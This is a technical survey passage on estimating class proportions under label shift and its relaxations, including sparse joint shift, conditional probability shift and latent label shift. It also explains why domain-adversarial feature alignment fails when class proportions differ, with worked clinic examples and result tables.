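Chaudhari and colleagues prove that a simplified CoLOR can detect a new class better than the discriminator for linear models with one known class and more parameters than training examples. They measure detection by AUROC, the chance that a random example of the new class gets a higher novelty score than a random example of the known class. When the new class is rare and the background shift is within a certain range, the discriminator's AUROC is below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, and the simplified CoLOR's is above 0.9.

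They then tested CoLOR on scene photographs (SUN397), CIFAR-100 and Amazon product reviews. In SUN397, the known classes were indoor scenes whose subtypes changed in frequency, and the new class was a type of outdoor scene. In the table, OSCR is a combined score for classifying known classes correctly and not mistaking examples of the new class for them.

| Dataset | AUROC: discriminator | PULSE | CoLOR | OSCR: discriminator | PULSE | CoLOR |
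|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397, no background shift | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| SUN397 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

CoLOR was the best of the three detectors on every dataset with background shift. AUROC understates the difference on SUN397, because only about 7% of target images were new and even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. The area under the precision-recall curve takes this into account. CoLOR scored 0.91 on it and PULSE 0.15, while guessing would score about 0.07. On CIFAR-100, PULSE had the better combined score.

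PULSE also did poorly in the first row, where the known classes had not changed, so background shift can't be the whole reason for its low scores. The small size of the new class may be another reason. In PULSE's original tests the new class made up at least 21.5% of the target, and Chaudhari and colleagues found that existing methods detected new classes less well as those classes became rarer. Without background shift, the plain discriminator was nearly perfect and had a better combined score than CoLOR, so CoLOR's added complexity is worthwhile mainly when the known classes have changed. None of these measures assesses whether a method estimates the new class's share correctly.

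### When the new class overlaps with the known ones

PULSE and CoLOR both need regions that some classes never enter. Many natural distributions have no such regions. Two bell curves overlap everywhere, even if only slightly in the tails. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, allow complete overlap, but they restrict how the classes differ. They assume that for every class j, including the new one,

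p(x|y = j) = p(x|y = 1) · exp(aⱼ + bⱼ · φ(x)).

Class 1 can be any of the known classes, and its distribution can have any shape. The developer chooses the features φ(x) in advance, for example the input or the internal features of a pretrained network. The numbers aⱼ and bⱼ are unknown. Normal distributions with different centres and the same spread satisfy this formula exactly, with φ(x) = x.

The formula rules out the relabelling that made the clinic's answer ambiguous, because moving some ill patients into the new class would turn that class's distribution into a mixture of two exponential curves, which doesn't have the required form. Liu and colleagues prove that all the shares are identifiable if the new class is present, the bⱼ differ between classes and no feature is redundant.

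To estimate the shares, they use another EM procedure, which alternates between calculating each target input's class probabilities and refitting a logistic regression with k + 1 classes to the source and target data together. Unlike the MLLS objective, this one can have several local maxima, so they recommend trying several starting points. The likelihood also gives confidence intervals for the shares, including that of the new class, which PULSE doesn't provide.

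In a simulation with four overlapping bell curves in six dimensions, the new class made up 40% of 1,200 target examples. The new method's typical error in estimating that share was 4 percentage points, compared with about 10 for PULSE. The 95% intervals contained the true shares in 93% to 95% of the 1,000 runs. The test favoured the new method because the assumed formula was exactly true and strong positivity was false.

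Liu and colleagues also used real data on 2,000 mobile phones in four price ranges, with the most expensive range as the new class.

| Price range | True share | Semiparametric estimate | 95% interval | PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 20.7% | 18.5% to 23.0% | 11.2% |
| Medium | 20% | 18.8% | 16.6% to 21.0% | 13.3% |
| High | 20% | 19.1% | 17.0% to 21.4% | 36.8% |
| Very high (new) | 40% | 41.4% | 38.7% to 44.2% | 38.8% |

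PULSE's estimates were slightly closer for the new class but far off for the known ones, probably because phones in neighbouring price ranges are too similar for BBE to find a pure region. The semiparametric method classified 94.5% of phones correctly, compared with 78.9% for PULSE.

These phones have only 20 recorded features. Liu and colleagues leave high-dimensional features and the effects of a wrong formula to future work. A developer can check the formula on the known classes, which have labels, but can only assume it holds for the new class. The estimate of the new class's share depends on that assumption.

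## How far the estimate errs when classes change appearance

BBSE corrects the classifier's predictions on the target data using error rates measured on the source. If the classes look different in the target, those rates no longer apply, and the estimated proportions are wrong even with unlimited data. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) lists three conditions for the method and calls label shift the strongest of them.

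### The sensitivity formula

Let C_s be the source confusion matrix with each column rescaled to add up to 1, the form that Kimura uses. Let C_t be the same matrix for the target, which nobody can measure without labels, and let q be the true target proportions. The shares of predicted classes in the target are C_t·q. BBSE multiplies them by C_s⁻¹, so with unlimited data

q̂ = C_s⁻¹ · C_t · q

q̂ − q = C_s⁻¹ · (C_t − C_s) · q.

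The error equals the inverse of the source matrix, times the change in that matrix between source and target, times the true target proportions. It is zero under label shift, and also when the classes change in ways that don't affect the predictions.

For the clinic, let a and b be the flag rates among the ill and the healthy in the source, and a′ and b′ the rates in the target. If q is now the true share of ill patients, the formula becomes

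q̂ − q = [ q · (a′ − a) + (1 − q) · (b′ − b) ] / (a − b).

The cough rule has a = 80% and b = 10%, so we divide by 0.7.

| What changed in the classes | Truly ill | Flagged | BBSE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| 15% of the healthy cough | 10% | 21.5% | 16% |
| 17.8% of the healthy cough (the dusty autumn) | 10% | 24% | 20% |
| 60% of the ill cough | 30% | 25% | 21% |
| 15% of the healthy and 35% of the ill cough | 10% | 17% | 10% |

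In the second row, five extra false alarms per 100 healthy patients raise the estimate to 16%, although the true proportion is still 10%. In the fourth, a milder strain causes the estimate to miss part of a real epidemic. In the last row, the changes cancel out, so the estimate is right even though the label shift assumption is badly violated.

A change in a class's appearance affects the estimate more when that class is more common. When 10% of patients are ill, a rise of one percentage point in the flag rate among the healthy raises the estimate by 1.3 points, while the same rise among the ill raises it by only 0.14. The prevalence of rare diseases is therefore especially difficult to estimate. If 0.1% of patients are ill and the flag rate among the healthy rises by one point, the estimate is 1.5%, or 15 times the true proportion.

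Dividing by a − b magnifies the error when the predictor barely separates the classes. The weak test from earlier flags 50% of the ill and 40% of the healthy, so we divide by 0.1. If its false alarm rate rises from 40% to 45%, BBSE estimates that 55% of patients are ill when the true figure is 10%. With more than two classes, the length of the error vector is at most 1/σ times the length of (C_t − C_s)·q, where σ is the smallest singular value of C_s.

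A developer who can put an upper bound on how much each class's flag rate has changed can therefore bound the error in the estimate. If neither flag rate has moved by more than 2 points, the cough rule's estimate is off by at most 2.9 points and the weak test's by at most 20, plus sampling error in both cases. The bound on the flag rates has to come from outside knowledge or from target labels.

### Why more data does not help

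The formula includes neither sample size, so larger samples do not reduce this error. Lipton and colleagues proved error bounds that shrink as the samples grow, but these bounds assume label shift and so cover only sampling error. If 15% of the healthy now cough and the clinic knows its source rates exactly, the 95% interval with 100 target patients runs from about 5% to 28%, which includes the true 10%. With 100,000 patients, it runs from 16.1% to 16.8%, which excludes the true value.

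Li and colleagues saw the same thing with prediction sets. They simulated normally distributed classes and gave the target classes more spread than the source classes. Sets based on a single estimate of the weights fell short of the intended 90% coverage at every sample size. Sets based on the true weights also fell short, because the held-out source scores no longer described the target classes. Sets that allowed for uncertainty in the weights stayed above 90% with small and moderate samples, because the limits on the weights were wide enough to offset the error. As the samples grew, the limits narrowed and coverage fell towards that of the sets based on a single estimate.

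Maximum likelihood tolerates a few strange inputs, but it gives the same 20% estimate as BBSE in the dusty autumn when the clinic records only whether patients cough.

Another approach is to replace label shift with a weaker assumption that still gives a definite answer. Several papers do this by specifying which part of the classes' appearance may change.

### Label shift with a recorded nuisance factor

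Suppose the dust affects only people who work outdoors, and the clinic recorded which patients in the source data worked outdoors. Its patients then fall into four groups.

| Group | Share who cough | Share of source | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, outdoor work | 80% | 1% | 4.9% |
| Ill, indoor work | 80% | 9% | 5.1% |
| Healthy, outdoor work | 28% | 9% | 44% |
| Healthy, indoor work | 8% | 81% | 46% |

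These figures reproduce both the source, where 10% of healthy patients cough, and the dusty autumn, where almost 18% do. Healthy patients as a whole look different in the autumn only because the sizes of the groups have changed. Patients within each group look the same as before, so label shift holds for the four groups although it fails for the two classes.

Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, build a method on this idea. If z is the nuisance factor, here the type of work, they assume that p(x|y, z) stays the same while p(y, z) changes in any way. The developer needs z in the source data but not in the target:

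1. Train a classifier on the source to predict the combination of class and factor, and calibrate it with BCTS.
2. Estimate the share of each combination in the target with the EM procedure.
3. Adjust the predictions to these shares, then add up the probabilities for each class.

As with ordinary label shift, the shares are identifiable if the distributions of the combinations are linearly independent. Coughing alone can't separate four groups, because it gives one equation for three unknown shares. If outdoor work also caused red eyes, the four combinations of cough and red eyes could supply enough equations.

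Sun and colleagues studied spurious correlations, such as a link between patients' sex and a disease that holds in one hospital but not another. A common remedy is to train an invariant classifier, which ignores the correlated factor, in this case sex. They argue that this wastes information, because if the disease is more common among men in the target population, a patient's sex is useful evidence when the scan is ambiguous.

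One test used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, to predict fluid around the lungs, with sex as the factor. Sex and fluid were strongly linked in the training data, and the 21 target sets ranged from an even stronger link to its complete reversal. The unadapted classifier got steadily worse as the target sets differed more from the training data. Invariant classifiers performed about equally well on every target set. The adapted classifier did better than both, except when sex and fluid were unrelated in the target set, where it only matched the invariant ones. Tests on coloured handwritten digits showed the same pattern.

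Results on standard benchmarks were less consistent. On photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the method raised average accuracy from 93.2% to 95.2%. On online comments, it lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 85.0%. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that using sex in a diagnosis may also be unacceptable for other reasons.

The assumption becomes more plausible as the developer records more factors, but each yes-or-no factor doubles the number of combinations. Ten such factors and two classes give 2,048 combinations, and the source must contain examples of every combination that occurs in the target.

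### Sparse joint shift

If the clinic also asks its target patients whether they work indoors or outdoors, it can apply BBSE to each group and get the correct answer using cough as the only sign. Among outdoor workers, 33.2% cough, so the estimate is (33.2 − 28)/(80 − 28), or 10% ill. Among indoor workers, 15.2% cough, and (15.2 − 8)/(80 − 8) also gives 10%.

This works because the clinic knows that type of work is the feature to split by. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, allow the relevant features to be unknown. Under sparse joint shift, there is some set I of at most m input features for which

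p_t(other features | features in I, y) = p_s(other features | features in I, y).

The class and the features in I may change together in any way. For example, a company predicts which customers will leave. Two years later, customers leave more often in some states and less often in others, but within each state, those who leave and those who stay look the same as before. The assumption includes ordinary label shift, which is the case m = 0, and covariate shift that involves only a few features.

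The target distribution is identifiable if the features outside the shifted set I still distinguish the classes. For every rival set J of up to m features, the distributions of the remaining features must be linearly independent across classes when the values of all features in I and J are fixed. The condition covers every rival set because attributing the change to the wrong features might otherwise fit the data equally well. It fails if more than half of the features may shift, because I and J together may then include every feature.

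Chen and colleagues' estimator, SEES, weights the source inputs to match the target inputs. Ordinary label shift weights depend only on the class, but SEES weights may also depend on up to m features. For features with a limited number of values, SEES-d solves a regression for each candidate set of features and keeps the set with the best match. For continuous features, SEES-c solves one optimisation problem with a penalty that favours few features.

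One experiment with SEES-d used COVID-19 test data, resampled so that 40% of both younger and older people were positive in the source. In the target, 50% of the younger and 80% of the older people were positive. SEES-d identified age as the feature that had shifted. It estimated that the classifier's accuracy had changed by 16.7 percentage points, close to the true change of 15.5. BBSE estimated a change of 26.3 points, and a method for covariate shift estimated 1.6.

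They also used real differences between states and between years. The table gives the typical error in the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Data | SEES-c | SEES-d | BBSE | Covariate shift method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, across states | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income, across states | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance, across years | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

The employment and insurance results are better evidence than a simulation, because nobody constructed the data to satisfy the assumption. SEES improved on BBSE by a large margin for employment, but by little or nothing for insurance. Under pure label shift, SEES was slightly worse than BBSE. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) also points out inconsistencies in the SEES algorithms that could keep them from finding the best solution.

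### Conditional probability shift

Label shift methods can miss a harmful change when the overall class proportions stay the same. *A generalized approach to label shift* (Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2025) gives an example with two equally large age groups. A disease affects 20% of the younger group and 40% of the older group in the source population, but 10% and 50% in the target population. The overall rate is 30% in both populations, so ordinary importance weights all equal 1 and make no correction.

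They call this conditional probability shift. The developer chooses some features z, here age. The chance of each class given z changes, while p(x|y, z), the distribution of the other features given the class and z, stays the same. The corrected probabilities are

p_t(y|x, z) ∝ p_s(y|x, z) · p_t(y|z) / p_s(y|z).

This is the usual reweighting formula with separate weights for each value of z. If the source model gives a patient a 60% chance of having the disease, the corrected chance is 69% for an older patient and 40% for a younger one.

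The assumption is sparse joint shift, excluding the case in which only the frequency of z changes. That case needs no correction if the model already uses z. In the dusty autumn, for example, 10% of both outdoor and indoor workers are ill, as in the source, so a model that used both cough and type of work would remain accurate, even though the model that uses only the cough does not.

For each value of z, estimating the class proportions is an ordinary label shift problem. It has one solution if the classes' distributions over the other features are linearly independent at that value. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk model p_t(y|z) with a logistic regression to avoid a separate estimate for every value of z. Their EM procedure alternates between adjusting the target probabilities and fitting the regression to them. The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but they don't prove that the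 procedure reaches the best solution.

The test used records of 33,166 intensive care patients. In the source samples, a disease was equally common among patients over 60 and younger patients, but in the target it was more common among the older group. The table covers chronic lung disease when its share among older patients rose by 70 percentage points. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on patients with the disease and on patients without it.

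| Share with disease in source | No correction | MLLS | SEES | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 63% | 61% | 80% |
| 10% | 52% | 64% | 77% | 84% |
| 20% | 58% | 64% | 86% | 85% |

These shifts are extreme. When the share among older patients rose from 5% to 35%, the new method reached 61% and MLLS 57%. SEES usually had slightly better balanced accuracy than the new method when the base classifier was a neural network. With logistic regression, the new method took 91 seconds, SEES took 429 and MLLS took 0.1.

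Teisseyre and Mielniczuk leave open how to choose z from data and whether the method withstands small violations of its assumption. For simple predictors, we can partly answer the second question with the sensitivity formula, because it applies within each group. Among the clinic's outdoor workers, the cough flags 80% of the ill and 28% of the healthy, so we divide by the difference, 0.52, instead of 0.7. If the false-alarm rate in that group rises by another percentage point, the group's estimate rises by 1.7 points, compared with 1.3 for the whole clinic. Splitting patients into groups removes the error due to the recorded factor, but it can make the estimates more sensitive to anything else that changes.

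### Factorizable joint shift

An epidemic may raise the share of ill people while a public campaign urges anyone with a cough to visit the clinic. The epidemic causes label shift and the campaign then causes covariate shift. Factorizable joint shift covers all such combinations. It requires that

p_t(x, y) = p_s(x, y) · h(x) · g(y)

for some functions h and g. If h is constant, this is label shift, and if g is constant, it is covariate shift.

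Under this assumption, unlabelled data don't determine g. In the clinic, we can multiply every patient's odds of illness by any positive number, then choose h so that 24% of patients cough. Multiplying the odds by 1 gives the covariate shift answer of 13% ill, multiplying by 2.25 gives the label shift answer of 20%, and multiplying by 10 gives 37%. Every share between 0% and 100% is possible, so the assumption alone doesn't help us estimate the proportions. *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (Tasche, 2026) examines what further conditions might determine g.

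Tasche therefore adds the constraint that g(y) equals the importance weight w(y), so that h changes which inputs are common within a class but not the class's share of the population. The campaign would violate this constraint because the ill cough more often than the healthy, so a larger proportion of them would respond.

Under the constraint, the EM procedure for ordinary label shift can estimate the class proportions. If it converges to positive proportions under suitable conditions, h can be defined from the remaining mismatch between the fitted mixture and the target inputs. The model then fits the target inputs exactly, and the class proportions and corrected probabilities are the same as under label shift. Tasche also connects the constraint to generalized label shift, which assumes label shift only in a transformed version of the inputs.

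This gives MLLS a broader justification, but the exact fit isn't evidence that the estimate is right. For the mild and severe coughs recorded in the dusty autumn, MLLS estimates 16%, and the mixture with that proportion doesn't match the data. Adding h makes the match exact but brings the estimate no closer to the true 10%.

The theory also covers numerical labels, such as the size of an insurance claim, but the answer may then depend on where the procedure starts. In Tasche's example, the input has two possible values, and 40% of target inputs have the first one. Three starting points all reproduced the 40% almost exactly but led to clearly different label distributions, because two input values provide too little information to determine the whole distribution. The source distribution is a natural starting point, but the data give no reason to prefer it.

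### Latent label shift

The methods so far learn what each class looks like from labelled source data. *Unsupervised Learning under Latent Label Shift* (Roberts, Mani and colleagues, 2022) instead uses several unlabelled populations, or domains. The class proportions differ between domains, but each class looks the same in all of them.

Their example is a species whose caterpillars and butterflies look nothing alike. Suppose it makes up 80% of the insects in one meadow and 20% in another. Its caterpillars and butterflies are both four times as common in the first meadow, which suggests they belong together. Given equal numbers of photographs from the two meadows, a perfect model for guessing where each was taken would give every unmistakable image of the species an 80% chance of coming from the first.

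Roberts and colleagues prove that the proportions in every domain, and the probability of each class for each input, are identifiable under four main conditions:

- The developer knows the number of classes.
- There are at least as many domains as classes.
- The proportions vary enough between domains that no class's pattern is a weighted combination of the others'.
- Every class has some inputs that no other class produces.

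The classes come without names, so someone still has to find out which group is which species.

DDFA trains a network to predict the domain of each input and groups inputs with similar predictions. It counts how often each group occurs in each domain, then factors this table into two non-negative tables, one describing the classes and the other their proportions in each domain. Topic modeling uses the same mathematics to find topics in a collection of documents, where documents correspond to domains, topics to classes and words to inputs.

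On photographs of two species at different stages of life, with two domains and very uneven proportions, DDFA classified 95% of images correctly. SCAN, a method that groups images by visual similarity, classified 59% correctly. With more similar proportions, DDFA scored 68% and SCAN 60%. On CIFAR-100 images grouped into 20 classes, with 20 domains, DDFA scored 81% and SCAN 45% when the proportions were very uneven. When the domains had similar proportions, DDFA fell to 36% and SCAN scored 44%. DDFA has an advantage in this comparison because it uses the domains and SCAN doesn't. Roberts and colleagues created the domains by resampling, and they have no guarantee that DDFA's grouping step finds the right groups.

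Latent label shift still requires each class to look the same, but only across the unlabelled domains. If the same dust affected every clinic in a region, the clinics' old confusion matrices would be wrong, but differences between the clinics could still reveal the proportions. The clinics would need one sign that only ill patients have and another that only healthy patients have. Coughing alone would not be enough, because healthy patients cough too.

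The table compares the assumptions. "Separable" means that the relevant distributions are linearly independent.

| Assumption | What may change | What must stay fixed | What is identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | Class proportions | Appearance of each class | Class proportions, if the classes are separable |
| Label shift with a nuisance factor | Shares of each combination of class and factor | Appearance of each combination | Those shares, if the combinations are separable |
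| Sparse joint shift | Classes together with a few unknown features | Other features, given the class and those few | The whole target distribution, if the classes stay separable for every rival set of features |
| Conditional probability shift | Chance of each class given chosen features, and how common those features are | Other features, given the class and the chosen ones | Class proportions at each value of the chosen features, if the classes are separable there |
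| Factorizable joint shift | Class proportions, then the frequency of inputs | Relative odds of the classes between any two inputs | No unique class proportions without a further constraint |
| Latent label shift | Class proportions across unlabelled domains | Appearance of each class across those domains | Proportions in every domain but not the classes' names, under the four conditions above |

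## Why matching feature distributions fails when class proportions differ

Unlike the methods in the previous section, domain alignment doesn't specify which part of a class's appearance may change. It trains a neural network to compute internal features with the same distribution in source and target, so that a classifier trained on the source features might also work on the target. This can work well when each class is as common in the target as in the source. When class proportions differ, a classifier that uses exactly matched features is certain to make mistakes.

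### Domain-adversarial training

The best-known version is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) describe in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. An encoder turns each input into features. A label classifier predicts the class from the features of source examples, and a domain classifier predicts whether the features came from the source or the target. Each classifier minimises its own loss, while the encoder minimises

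label loss − λ · domain loss.

The encoder is therefore trained to produce features that separate the classes but make the domains hard to distinguish, and λ sets the balance between these two goals. In practice, a "gradient reversal layer" between the encoder and the domain classifier passes the features forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so ordinary training software can handle the whole network.

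In one small test, the two classes formed interlocking crescents, and the target data were the same crescents rotated by 35 degrees. DANN classified every target point correctly, and an ordinary network did not. Both classes had the same number of points in source and target.

DANN is still in use. *MASH-Bench* (2026) tests models that classify the risk level of mass shootings. DANN was the only adaptation method there that worked at all on a second data source, though it missed more than half of that source's most serious incidents.

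### The error bound and its third term

The motivation for DANN is a bound that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) prove in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Leaving out sampling error, every classifier h in a chosen family satisfies

target error ≤ source error + D + J.

D is the largest difference between how often two classifiers in the family disagree on the source and how often the same two disagree on the target. J, the joint error, is the sum of the source and target errors of h*, the classifier that minimizes this sum.

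On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most D higher on the target than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Combining these facts proves the bound.

DANN reduces the source error directly and reduces D by making the domains hard to tell apart. J depends on target labels, so DANN can't measure it. J is constant for fixed features, but DANN changes the features, so J can rise while the other two terms fall.

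Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which J goes from 0 to 1. The source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are in class 1. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are in class 1. A classifier that picks class 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no mistakes in either domain. The encoder then adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their distributions match exactly, but the upper half is class 1 in the source and class 0 in the target. Any classifier is wrong about each feature value in exactly one of the two domains, so its two error rates add up to 100%.

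### Why exact matching forces errors

In that example, class 1 makes up half of the inputs in both domains, and a different encoder would have avoided the problem. When the class proportions differ, no encoder that matches the feature distributions exactly can avoid it.

Suppose a share ρ_s of the source and ρ_t of the target is positive. If the features have the same distribution in both, any classifier that uses them predicts "positive" at the same rate r in both. A classifier that predicts 50% positives when 90% are positive must be wrong at least 40% of the time, and in general its error is at least the gap between the predicted and true shares. So

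source error + target error ≥ |r − ρ_s| + |r − ρ_t| ≥ |ρ_s − ρ_t|.

If 50% of source examples and 90% of target examples are positive, and the feature distributions match exactly, the classifier's source and target error rates add up to at least 40 percentage points. If training removes all source errors, at least 40% of the target predictions are wrong. More data or a larger network doesn't lower this minimum. With more than two classes, the minimum for the sum of the two error rates is half the sum of the absolute differences in class proportions.

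The clinic example shows that an encoder may have to discard useful information to match the feature distributions. In the source 17% of patients cough, and in the target 24% do. If coughing is the only input, a fixed rule can produce matching features only by ignoring the cough. The doctor then has no information about individual patients and treats nobody, which is wrong for 10% of source patients and 20% of target patients. Under label shift, each class looks the same in the source and the target, so alignment had no change in appearance to remove.

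Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, prove that if class proportions differ between two populations, the feature distributions can't match both overall and within each class, unless the classes' feature distributions are linearly dependent. If each class matches, the overall distributions mix the same class distributions in different proportions. Luo and Ren also point out that no encoder can change how common the classes are, so something else has to correct for the proportions. No reweighting is needed if the features match within each class and the classes don't overlap, because one classifier can then be perfect on both populations.

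### The information-theoretic lower bound

Zhao and colleagues had proved a bound of this kind that also covers imperfect matching. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance d, a measure of the difference between two distributions that runs from 0 to 1. If the class proportions are at least as far apart as the features,

source error + target error ≥ ½ · (d(class proportions) − d(features))².

When the features match exactly, Zhao and colleagues' bound is much weaker than the simple argument. It gives 7 points instead of 40 with 50% and 90% positives, and 0.7 points instead of 10 in the clinic. They say the bound may not be the tightest possible. It also holds when source and target have separate encoders, so using two encoders doesn't avoid the problem.

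*Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (2021) criticizes the bound because it is zero when the class proportions are equal, as they are in the example presented with it, where the errors added up to 100%. Equal proportions remove one reason for alignment to fail, but they don't guarantee that it works.

Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on three collections of digits with different class proportions. In all four transfers they plot, target accuracy rose quickly, usually peaked within ten iterations, and then slowly fell while source accuracy kept improving. We would expect this pattern if better matching forces more target errors, but ordinary overtraining could look similar. The decline is also a practical problem because a developer without target labels can't see the peak.

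### Asymmetrically relaxed alignment

Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, replace exact matching with a weaker requirement. For every feature value z,

p_t(z) / p_s(z) ≤ 1 + β.

Target features may be up to 1 + β times as common as in the source, and may be arbitrarily rarer. The target must therefore stay within the region that the source covers, but can fill it in different proportions. A perfect classifier is possible only if 1 + β is at least the largest importance weight. If positives make up 50% of the source and 90% of the target, that weight is 1.8, so β must be at least 0.8. In the clinic it is 2, so β must be at least 1. A developer who doesn't know the target proportions has to guess β, and a higher guess gives a looser error bound.

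Even with the right β, the encoder can match the target classes to the wrong source classes. Suppose the source images form two separate groups, 50% cats and 50% dogs. The target also has two groups, with 90% and 10% of its images, and neither closely resembles the source. The encoder could place the large target group on the source's cats and the small one on its dogs, or the other way round. Both placements satisfy the requirement with β = 0.8 and give zero source error, but one classifies every target image correctly and the other gets every one wrong.

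To rule this out, Wu and colleagues assume that the target consists of connected clusters, each with a single label and each overlapping with the source. For example, the source might contain small and medium-sized cats and dogs, and the target medium-sized and large ones. A continuous encoder can't split a connected cluster across the gap between the source's cats and dogs, so the large cats must stay with the medium-sized ones. If the encoder also keeps the two source classes a fixed distance apart, zero source error implies zero target error.

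In the general case, they prove that

target error ≤ (1 + β) · source error + 3δ₁ + 2(1 + β)δ₂ + δ₃.

Here δ₁ is the share of the target that breaks the density requirement, δ₂ is the share of the source that lies outside two well-separated regions, one for each class, and δ₃ is the share of the target that has no chain of similar inputs, all with the same label, leading back to the source. Only δ₃ requires target labels to check. The theory also assumes that identical inputs always have the same label, which isn't true of coughing patients.

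One way to train such a network is to compare the target, in each batch, only with the fraction 1/(1 + β) of source examples that look most like it. This method was tested on artificial data with 50% positives in the source and 90% in the target. A source-only classifier had 89% accuracy and DANN had 59%, close to the 60% limit that the simple argument gives for a classifier with no source errors. Relaxed alignment reached 99.9%. When the target was balanced too, all the alignment methods exceeded 99%, so the change in proportions made DANN fail.

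They then transferred between MNIST and USPS, another collection of handwritten digits. The source always contained all ten digits in equal shares. The table gives target accuracy.

| Target | Source-only | DANN | Relaxed, β = 1 | Relaxed, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS, digits 0–4 | 74.3% | 50.0% | 71.6% | 81.0% |
| USPS, digits 5–9 | 59.5% | 28.2% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| USPS, all digits | 66.7% | 78.5% | 81.0% | 82.0% |
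| MNIST, digits 0–4 | 69.4% | 57.6% | 68.2% | 83.5% |
| MNIST, digits 5–9 | 30.3% | 37.1% | 45.4% | 41.1% |
| MNIST, all digits | 49.4% | 81.9% | 78.8% | 75.6% |

When half the digits are missing from the target, the remaining digits are about twice as common, so β = 1 should be roughly enough. But β = 1 did worse than no adaptation in three of the four cases, while β = 4 did better in all four. A developer without target labels could not have known which to choose.

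### Generalized label shift

A different repair is to estimate the class proportions and correct for them during alignment. Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, assume that label shift holds for some features z = g(x), even if it fails for the inputs:

p_s(z|y) = p_t(z|y) for every class y.

For example, two collections of digits may differ in style even though each digit has a similar outline in both. Features that are the same for every input also satisfy the assumption, so the assumption is useful only if the features still separate the classes.

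For any classifier, they prove that

|source error − target error| ≤ B · Σ_y |p_s(y) − p_t(y)| + 2(k − 1) · Δ.

B is the classifier's highest error rate on any source class. Δ is the largest change, between source and target, in how often it mistakes one class for another. Under generalized label shift, Δ is zero and the source and target errors add up to at most 2B. For the clinic's cough rule, B is 20% and the class proportions differ by 0.2 in total, so the two errors can differ by at most 4 percentage points. The actual errors are 11% and 12%.

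If the assumption fails, Δ can dominate. With ten classes, its multiplier is 18, so a one-point change could allow an 18-point gap. Luo and Ren's bound doesn't grow with the number of classes in this way, but it is looser when the main problem is the class proportions. Measuring Δ or the corresponding term in their bound requires target labels.

The algorithm, IWDAN, adds importance weights to DANN:

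1. Start with all weights equal to 1.
2. Train the network for one pass over the data. Weight the source examples by class in the domain classifier's loss, and give every class equal influence in the label classifier's loss.
3. During the pass, average the label classifier's predictions to get a soft confusion matrix C for the source and the predicted shares μ for the target.
4. Find the non-negative weights w that minimise ‖μ − C·w‖² and imply proportions that add up to 1.
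5. Average these with the previous weights, and repeat from step 2.

Step 4 is a constrained version of BBSE. Unlike Lipton and colleagues, they measure the confusion matrix on the training examples.

They tested IWDAN on digits, on a transfer from synthetic to real images (VisDA) and on pictures of everyday objects (Office-Home). For the unbalanced versions, they discarded 70% of the source examples in half the classes. The last column shows the results with the true weights.

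| Dataset | No adaptation | DANN | IWDAN | IWDAN, true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 77.2% | 93.2% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| Digits, unbalanced | 75.7% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| VisDA | 48.4% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 64.2% |
| VisDA, unbalanced | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Office-Home | 56.4% | 59.6% | 62.3% | 64.7% |
| Office-Home, unbalanced | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

Reweighting helps most where the proportions differ most. IWDAN also beat DANN on all 100 further digit tasks with various classes subsampled. Nearly all the gain comes from the weights in the domain classifier's loss. Adding these weights alone raised DANN's accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4% on the unbalanced digits. But the figures are the best test accuracy at any point in training, and a developer would need target labels to know when to stop. Tachet des Combes and colleagues chose this measure to be fair to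 DANN, whose accuracy falls as training goes on.

The estimated weights came close to the true ones but didn't reach them, and there is no guarantee that they will. If the source error is zero and the features match under some set of weights, step 4 returns those same weights, even if they are wrong. Suppose the source has 50% positives, the target has 90%, and the first pass matches the features perfectly with all weights at 1. The classifier then predicts 50% positives in the target, so step 4 returns weights of 1 again, as if the class proportions had not changed.

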